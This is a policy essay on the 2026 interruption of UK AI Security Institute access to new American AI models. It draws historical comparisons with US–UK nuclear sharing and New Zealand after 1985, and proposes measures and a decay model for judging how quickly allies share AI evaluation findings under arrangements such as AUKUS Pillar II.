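The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Reuters repeated the story without confirming it, and the White House and both companies did not immediately reply to its questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Better evidence came a day later, when Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on the record that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest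 AI models, minister says*, he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not give a full list, so it is unclear whether UK AISI was also testing Mythos 5.1.

| Claim | Who stands behind it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The US restricted all foreign access in June | Anthropic, and two news agencies that saw the letter | Firm |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI | The institute's director | Firm |
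| It did so because the US asked | Unnamed British officials, who only suspected it | Unproven |
| The White House wanted to test new models before Britain did | Unnamed American and British officials | Fairly firm |
| It withdrew the request in October | The Telegraph, with partial support from a British minister | Firm on renewed testing, weak on the terms |

Some later accounts are more certain than this evidence allows. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, for example, states that the White House request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that the interruption lasted 17 days, but that is the time between two newspaper reports. Nobody has published when the request began or ended.

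### Was it a rupture?

UK AISI kept some access throughout. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, but Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 that month without the institute's testing. De Zoete wrote that the institute's relationships let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. ITPro could not confirm whether the companies had withheld from the institute the three models they launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's report.

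The American request also sounds more like a delay than a ban. Putting American testers first is consistent with the June executive order, and an ally can accept it if the American review is quick. Suppose a developer finishes a model six weeks before launch. If the American review takes two weeks, UK AISI has four weeks left. If it takes all six, British testers get the model no earlier than the public does, even though nobody has formally refused them access. The officials who described the policy gave no time limit.

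The American reason is also fair. A government that learns of a new hacking ability will want to repair its own networks before more people can use it, and each extra tester adds some risk of a leak. But the argument supports a short delay much better than a long one. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and UK AISI may find model flaws that the Americans missed.

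Narayan did not treat the October result as permanent. He told Bloomberg that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

### Britain's twelve years without American nuclear secrets

The United States had cut Britain off far more completely in 1946. British scientists had helped build the wartime atomic bomb, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 and 1944 to work together on nuclear research during and after the war. Both agreements were secret, and most members of Congress did not know about them when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act). The act made it a crime to give controlled nuclear information to any other country, including Britain.

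Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. In the meantime, it regained some access to American information by trading for it. Under an informal arrangement of January 1948, Britain let the Americans have uranium ore that the two countries controlled jointly and gave up its claim to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. In return, it received information on a few subjects, but not on weapon design. The two governments then discussed closer cooperation until 1950, when Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in its own programme, for spying for the Soviet Union.

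Full exchange resumed only after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. That month, in the declaration that also gave rise to TTCP, President Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November. In the summer of 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" of their own, a condition that only Britain met. The two countries signed the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July, and it still governs their nuclear exchange.

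Britain's own capability clearly mattered, since Congress wrote it into the law. But Britain had had a bomb for more than five years by then, so capability alone had not been enough. Sputnik gave Washington a reason to hurry. The binding agreement came at the end of this process, and it has endured partly because Congress changed the law before it was signed, support that the wartime agreements never had.

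### New Zealand after 1985

New Zealand's government refused a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan in February 1985 because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. Washington cancelled military exercises and cut back the intelligence it supplied. In August 1986 it suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty, the defence pact that also includes Australia. New Zealand put its ban on nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships into law the following year and has never repealed it. The two countries formally restored close defence cooperation only with declarations signed in 2010 and 2012, and an American warship did not visit until 2016.

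But New Zealand kept its place in TTCP. It signed the programme's memorandum alongside the United States in 1995, while the American security guarantee was still suspended. TTCP's principals decide unanimously, so the United States accepted a formal New Zealand veto over a joint defence programme while refusing to treat the country as an ally.

The United States most likely let New Zealand stay in TTCP because expelling it would have drawn little attention. Washington wanted to discourage other allies from copying the ban, and cancelling a naval exercise was a much clearer warning than removing a few scientists from a materials panel would have been. Expelling New Zealand would also have disrupted work that the other four members valued.

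But membership doesn't show how much New Zealand received. TTCP members can limit a report to fewer than five countries, so the Americans could have left New Zealand out of sensitive work while it remained a member. Australia kept up its own defence ties with New Zealand, but under originator control it could not pass on American secrets without American permission.

The United States suspended its treaty obligations to New Zealand even though the treaty was binding and had been in force for more than thirty years. The cooperation that survived was routine technical work that few politicians noticed.

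UK AISI would find it hard to follow that example. The week of Politico's report, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the institute at the United Nations as a future leader in AI regulation and safety, while President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Nobody has shown that this disagreement affected access to models, but it tied a technical arrangement to a political argument. High-level politics may also have helped end the dispute. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together.

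Quiet arrangements are also harder to hold to account. UK AISI's director told Parliament that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1, which is largely why the public has firm confirmation of it. If the institute had kept its work with developers private, it might have lost access without anyone outside government noticing.

### What a dependent ally can do

*Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes UK AISI's position as a "system of patronage" that depends on the goodwill of American companies and perhaps their government. An ally can reduce that dependence in several ways, but not all of them would have worked against both of the 2026 restrictions.

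| Remedy | Would it have helped in June? | Would it have helped in September? |
|---|---|---|
| Written terms with the US government | Only if they exempted allied testers from emergency controls | Yes, if they limited how long American testers could take |
| Testing skill to trade | Evidently not; UK AISI had just helped test Fable 5 | Possibly, but no official has said that it won the reversal |
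| A contract with the developer | No, the company had to obey the order | Perhaps, because the White House made a request |
| Tests of released models | No, Anthropic had switched both models off | Yes for models on general sale, no for Mythos 5.1 |

Britain could accept that American testers go first, but ask for written terms that set a deadline. For example, UK AISI might receive a model 14 days after the American testers do, unless a named US official objects in writing. If the official objects, CAISI would send UK AISI a short warning about any danger it has found. These terms would respect the stated American reason for the delay and give a cautious developer proof that it had permission to share.

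The United States could still withdraw from such an agreement, and Congress could override it, as it did with the wartime nuclear promises. But a written deadline would at least make a breach obvious. At present, British officials may not be able to tell a slow review from a refusal. The October reversal came with no published terms, so Britain doesn't appear to have secured a deadline yet.

UK AISI's strongest recent evidence that it has testing skill to offer is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The institute spent five months building and securing it, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time the institute used it (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). In results published on 1 December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older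 GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026)). The institute reported that the models had done original security research, which it had not seen before.

An American official would want to know about a change like that, but might think the US could get similar tests at home. A US company, SpecterOps, helped build Zero Energy, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned that UK AISI faces growing competition from American nonprofits. The test also had faults. The institute had set up a router incorrectly, which gave the models an easier starting position than intended, and there were no human defenders.

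Evaluators also lose testing skill without access to the newest models, because they learn how hard a test is by trying it on them. If UK AISI had only had GPT-5.6 Sol, it might still think that Zero Energy was too difficult for AI. A long exclusion would weaken the expertise that Britain has to trade. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested that the institute also build up work that depends less on early access, such as its evaluation software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use. That work would make the institute useful to allies, but Inspect is open source, so Britain could not withhold it to regain access to a model.

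No contract would have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic faced legal penalties. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advised lawyers to review the clauses that apply when a government order or another outside event prevents a company from doing what it promised.

A contract could do more against an informal request, since a developer that complied with the request might breach the contract. But few companies would sign without an exception for requests from their own government. An ally would be more likely to get modest promises: immediate notice of any restriction, permission to keep using results it already has, and access as soon as the restriction ends.

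Britain could also pass a law requiring developers to submit models for testing, which UK AISI cannot currently compel them to do. But the law would give Britain little power over a model like Mythos 5.1, which its developer did not offer there, and some companies might respond by delaying their British launches.

An ally can test a publicly sold model without anyone's permission, and the tests can be quick and cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, ten runs would cost about $1,700 and might take less than a day if evaluators ran them at the same time. An institute with its tests ready could warn its government within a few days of a model's launch.

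However, it would be testing the public version, with safeguards on. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's cooperation. The public version might refuse to attack the network, and the testers would not learn what someone who stole the model or got past its safeguards could do with it.

Open-weight models partly solve this, because testers can remove the safeguards from their own copies. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. An excluded ally could therefore study roughly what the best American models could do about half a year earlier, which is useful for planning but too late for early warning.

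Britain is also paying for AI of its own. On 2 December it awarded the first contracts from a £180 million programme to two British companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. One company will help the armed forces run AI across their systems, and the other will try to make government computing cheaper. Neither contract is for a frontier model, so they fall far short of the independent nuclear capability Britain had by 1958.

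Australia may have a different kind of leverage. Anthropic is considering it as a second location for data centres to train its models, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. American export rules would still apply to models trained there, but Anthropic and the US government would have more to lose from a dispute with Australia. Australia could ask for testing rights before it approves the site, when its bargaining position is strongest. It would also have some support in Washington from Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, who said in November that the United States should not have withheld Mythos from its Five Eyes partners.

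## Judging whether a partnership delivers

A partnership can have agreements, secure links and frequent meetings yet deliver very little useful information to anyone. Outsiders find this hard to detect because ineffective partnerships also announce trials and sign memoranda.

In the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), institute fellow Bryce Barros proposed a stricter standard for Pillar II than counting initiatives or demonstrations. He would judge it by how well its equipment performs against requirements the partners have agreed, and by how long the partners take to get from an agreed need to first use in the armed forces. A channel for AI findings delivers information instead of equipment, so it needs its own measures.

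### Four measures of a working channel

For a warning, the most important measure is how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it. The partners should measure from when the evaluators record a result to when that person reads it. If they stop measuring when the file reaches the ally's embassy, the finding could sit there for a month without affecting the figure. They should publish the longest delay as well as the average, since one late warning may matter more than ten prompt routine reports.

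The share of requests granted is easy to calculate, but it can rise even when an ally receives fewer findings. Suppose an ally makes 40 requests in a year and receives 24 findings, or 60%. It learns that nobody will send it transcripts, so it stops asking for them. The next year it makes 25 requests and receives 20 findings. The share has risen to 80%, but the ally has received four fewer findings. The partners should therefore publish the number of requests and findings as well as the share, and count unanswered requests as refusals.

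A third measure is how often findings change decisions. An institute could write down its test plans before opening an ally's report, then note whether the report changed them. Findings that only confirm a plan still have some value, so the rate need not be 100%. But if a year of findings changed nothing, the originators were probably removing too much before sending them.

The last measure is how much duplicate work the partnership avoids. Sidharth Kaushal, a researcher at RUSI, told MPs that defence equipment that has passed all its tests in one country has to go through them again in the next, as happened with the Mk 45 naval gun on Britain's Type 26 frigates. AI institutes would save most by sharing the tests themselves. UK AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test, while ten runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on it would cost only about $1,700. Some repetition is still worth paying for,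 because a second institute may catch the first one's mistakes.

The public documents discussed here give none of these four figures for TTCP, Pillar II or the AI institutes. The table lists the closest information they contain.

| Measure | TTCP | Pillar II | AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from finding to receipt | Typical times for equipment transfers and Project Arrangements | Average time for some export licences | Nothing comparable |
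| Share of requests released | A rule that US officials record disclosures and refusals, but no totals | The share of licence requests that the excluded list would bar | Nothing comparable |
| Decisions changed | Selected success stories | Official statements that trials led to progress | Anthropic's account of safeguards it changed after government tests |
| Work not duplicated | Australia's claim that TTCP extends research at minimal cost | Nothing comparable | Nothing comparable |

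Anthropic's account is the best evidence in the table that a finding changed a decision, but the recipient was the developer, not an ally.

An information channel produces nothing as visible as a submarine, so without some figures nobody outside it can tell whether it works. There may be a case against relying on measures like these to assess the official who coordinates AUKUS for Britain, which was the job Kaushal was discussing. He pointed out that people in loosely defined roles have sometimes delivered very ambitious programmes. His example was Hyman Rickover, the American admiral behind the first nuclear submarines, whom people judged by whether the submarines arrived and worked.

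Institutes that lack records could run a drill. One of them would invent a finding, give it realistic markings, send it to an ally and time how long it took to reach a named evaluator. The drill would probably go faster than a real exchange, because no developer or intelligence agency would have a secret to protect. If even the drill took two months, the institutes would know they had a problem before they had to send a real warning.

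### What Pillar II has delivered

On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers announced Pillar II's first signature project at a summit in Singapore. The partners will develop payloads, such as sensors and weapons, and supporting systems for uncrewed underwater vehicles. They plan to use these for tasks including protecting seabed cables and pipelines, watching for threats and striking targets. Britain promised £150 million, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' briefing *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026).

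Deliveries are due to begin in 2027, between 7 and 19 months after the announcement. That would be quick by Barros's measure, but it would be more than five years after the partners launched AUKUS in September 2021. Measuring from the "agreed need" leaves out the time spent reaching agreement, so a partnership that takes years to agree looks faster than it is. For the same reason, AI institutes should count from the day of the finding, not the day somebody approved its release.

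The first deliveries may also involve less joint work than the announcement suggests. Each country will start with its own payloads, designed to fit the partners' vehicles, and joint development and production will come later, according to ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Partners Advance Submarine Program, Launch First Pillar II Signature Project*. A useful check in 2027 would be whether an Australian vehicle can carry a British payload without weeks of modification.

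The governments can fairly claim to have done more than this one project. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) from 19 November, Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the British prime minister's representative on AUKUS, reported significant progress on sonobuoys. He also thought the ITAR changes made a difference to almost the whole defence industry. The partners have also held a series of trials, most recently Maritime Big Play. In *AUKUS Turns Five* (2026), Charles Edel of CSIS, who has criticised Pillar II's lack of focus, credited AUKUS as a whole with building "the scaffolding for deterrence", but wrote that it still had to prove the scaffolding could bear weight.

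British MPs were less impressed by the trials. At their committee's final evidence session, they pointed out that recent exercises had connected equipment each country developed separately, while Pillar II originally aimed for them to develop it together. Air Marshal Tim Jones called the early work promising but admitted, "We are not scaling these things yet". He also accepted that the partners needed firmer deliverables and better ways to measure progress, according to the UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery say MPs*.

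The committee reported in April 2026 that Pillar II had "so far failed to deliver on its promise", as quoted in GB News' *Aukus submarine deal under threat due to UK's 'dwindling political leadership'*. That was a fair assessment of equipment in service, though it came a month before the signature project. John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, more or less conceded the point in Singapore. "For too long in AUKUS, we talked too much and delivered too little," he said, adding that this had now changed.

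### Why the first project took so long

The partners chose areas of technology before they defined the problems to solve. They named four broad areas in 2021 and added four more a few months later. Lovegrove told MPs that the ideas were "relatively immature" when the leaders announced them. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* blamed the delay on the partners setting shared technological ambitions before they had carefully chosen a strategic need.

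Barros would have the partners start by agreeing on a military problem, using scenarios they had written together. They would then check whether existing equipment or different tactics could solve it, and run experiments only on what was left. He also argued that a successful trial does not put anything into service unless it feeds into a decision about what to buy. His advice is persuasive, but he has the benefit of hindsight. In 2021 the leaders may have needed a broad list to get three governments interested at all.

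Shortening the list was slow. Lovegrove began reviewing AUKUS for the British government in September 2024 and delivered his review just before Christmas. He found "too many ideas in pillar 2 for my comfort" and recommended concentrating on far fewer. Almost a year later, the British and Australians had agreed on about four areas but were still waiting for the Americans to finish their own review. The first project followed about 17 months after his recommendation.

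All three countries had changed governments since 2021, and Lovegrove thought each had lost some leadership and knowledge of the programme. He believed the three current leaders had never held a three-way conversation about AUKUS. His own team had about three people, none of them completely full time. Each new government also wanted to examine the partnership for itself. Britain and Australia did so in private, according to CSIS's *The AUKUS Inflection*, and the British government had not published Lovegrove's findings when he gave evidence. Outsiders therefore depend on his summary, and he has an interest in the project's success.

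Companies were waiting as well. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) from 9 September, Sophia Gaston of King's College London described a stalemate in which governments asked industry what it could make while industry asked governments what they wanted. Ian Roome, an MP on the committee, later warned that small firms were spending money based on guesses about what AUKUS would need.

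Some press coverage of the September session is misleading about export reform. The Export Compliance Daily headline *AUKUS-ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* refers only to the reform, but Kaushal had said that Pillar II as a whole risked losing momentum. Gaston called the ITAR reforms "really significant" but complained that companies could not make full use of them because the three countries still did not fully recognise each other's security clearances and classifications.

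Export controls may still slow the signature project. Squire Patton Boggs noted in June that the Excluded Technologies List covered classified payloads for uncrewed underwater vehicles, close to what the partners had just agreed to build. The ministers promised to shorten the list, but no government had published an amendment by then.

### Should more countries join?

Both witnesses in September 2025 did not want Pillar II to admit other countries yet. Gaston argued that if three such closely matched countries could not produce results, a larger group would not be a convincing deterrent. Kaushal added that Japan's security clearance system was not strictly compatible with those of the Five Eyes countries, and that expanding the partnership risked diluting it.

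The British Ministry of Defence favoured expansion in principle. The minister Luke Pollard told the committee that it should go ahead only where it clearly benefited Britain and the existing partners. The MPs recommended shelving expansion for now.

Waiting to include Japan and South Korea deprives the current members of skills they could use. Gaston herself hoped that other countries could eventually join particular projects, and that their interest would press the three partners to deliver. If Pillar II adopted TTCP's rule that only the participating members approve a project, Japan could join one project without gaining a say over the others.

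The argument for waiting is weaker for AI evaluation, because Japan and South Korea already belong to the Network and incompatible clearances matter only for classified findings.

### What a delay costs

Epoch AI found that the lead on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks. At the average rate over that period, the lead would change about ten times in the 17 months between Lovegrove's recommendation and the signature project.

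Suppose a finding about the leading model loses half its value every seven weeks. If t is the delay and h is the time in which the finding loses half its value, the share left is:

0.5^(t ÷ h)

The table applies this to three kinds of finding. The seven-week figure comes from Epoch's data but is only a proxy for usefulness, and the other two figures are guesses.

| Finding | Loses half its value in | Left after 2 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
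|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score or warning about the leading model | 7 weeks | 42% | 8% | Under 1% |
| Set of difficult test tasks | 6 months | 79% | 50% | 25% |
| Test method | 2 years | 94% | 84% | 71% |

Each of these delays is realistic. A release that needs several agencies and a developer to agree could easily take two months. Under TTCP, an American equipment transfer typically takes three to six months, and a Project Arrangement typically takes 9 to 18 months. Even a delay of 16.6 days, the State Department's average for certain licences, would reduce a warning's value by about a fifth.

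The formula is too harsh in one respect, because companies keep using a model after a better one appears, and open-weight models take time to catch up with it. In UK AISI's cyber tests, this has recently taken four to seven months. If an ally learns what a closed model can do two months after its release, it has another two to five months to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. If it learns after six months, it has at most a month left and may already be two months late. If it learns after twelve, it is five to eight months late.

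The formula is too generous for a specific flaw, because a warning loses most of its value once the developer fixes the flaw. If the fix takes ten days, a two-month release process is far too slow.

A test method would lose very little of its usefulness if permission to share it came slowly, but any score in the same report would be delayed too.

### Is a report easier to share than a weapon?

One could object that Pillar II is a poor guide to how long sharing AI findings would take. An underwater payload needs a design, a budget and a factory, while a report already exists when someone requests it.

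Some evidence suggests that allies can start testing AI together sooner than they can start larger projects. The AUKUS partners exchanged AI models at Upavon in April 2023, 19 months after launching the partnership and about three years before they announced a signature project. The British and American AI institutes published joint test results within a year of signing their memorandum. The Business Council of Australia's *Australia's AUKUS Pillar II opportunity* proposed a shared facility for testing and evaluating AI as one of three low-risk projects that could start early. The council represents businesses that might profit from such a facility, but it was probably right that testing would be easier to start than building a new weapon.

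However, most of the delay before May 2026 came from deciding what to build and getting permission to work together, and very little came from building anything. Some of those obstacles would also affect a report.

| What slowed Pillar II | Would it slow an AI finding? |
|---|---|
| Too many possible projects | Hardly, because the finding already exists |
| Changes of government and official reviews | Sometimes, as when politics interrupted access to models in 2026 |
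| No clear orders for industry | No |
| Clearances and classifications that don't match | Yes, if the finding is classified |
| Export controls | Possibly, especially for transcripts and technical annexes |

Gaston's evidence about clearances and classifications is the most relevant to AI institutes. She said companies struggled with both even when working with their own branches in the other two countries. Part of the problem was therefore moving people and information between countries, which an institute would also have to do to share a classified finding.

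An AI finding is unlikely to take four and a half years to share, but it could still arrive too late, because a delay of a few months that would matter little for a weapon could make a warning useless. The AUKUS governments could give a much better indication of the likely delay by publishing how long Pillar II's working groups wait for permission to exchange a document, separately from how long they take to build anything.
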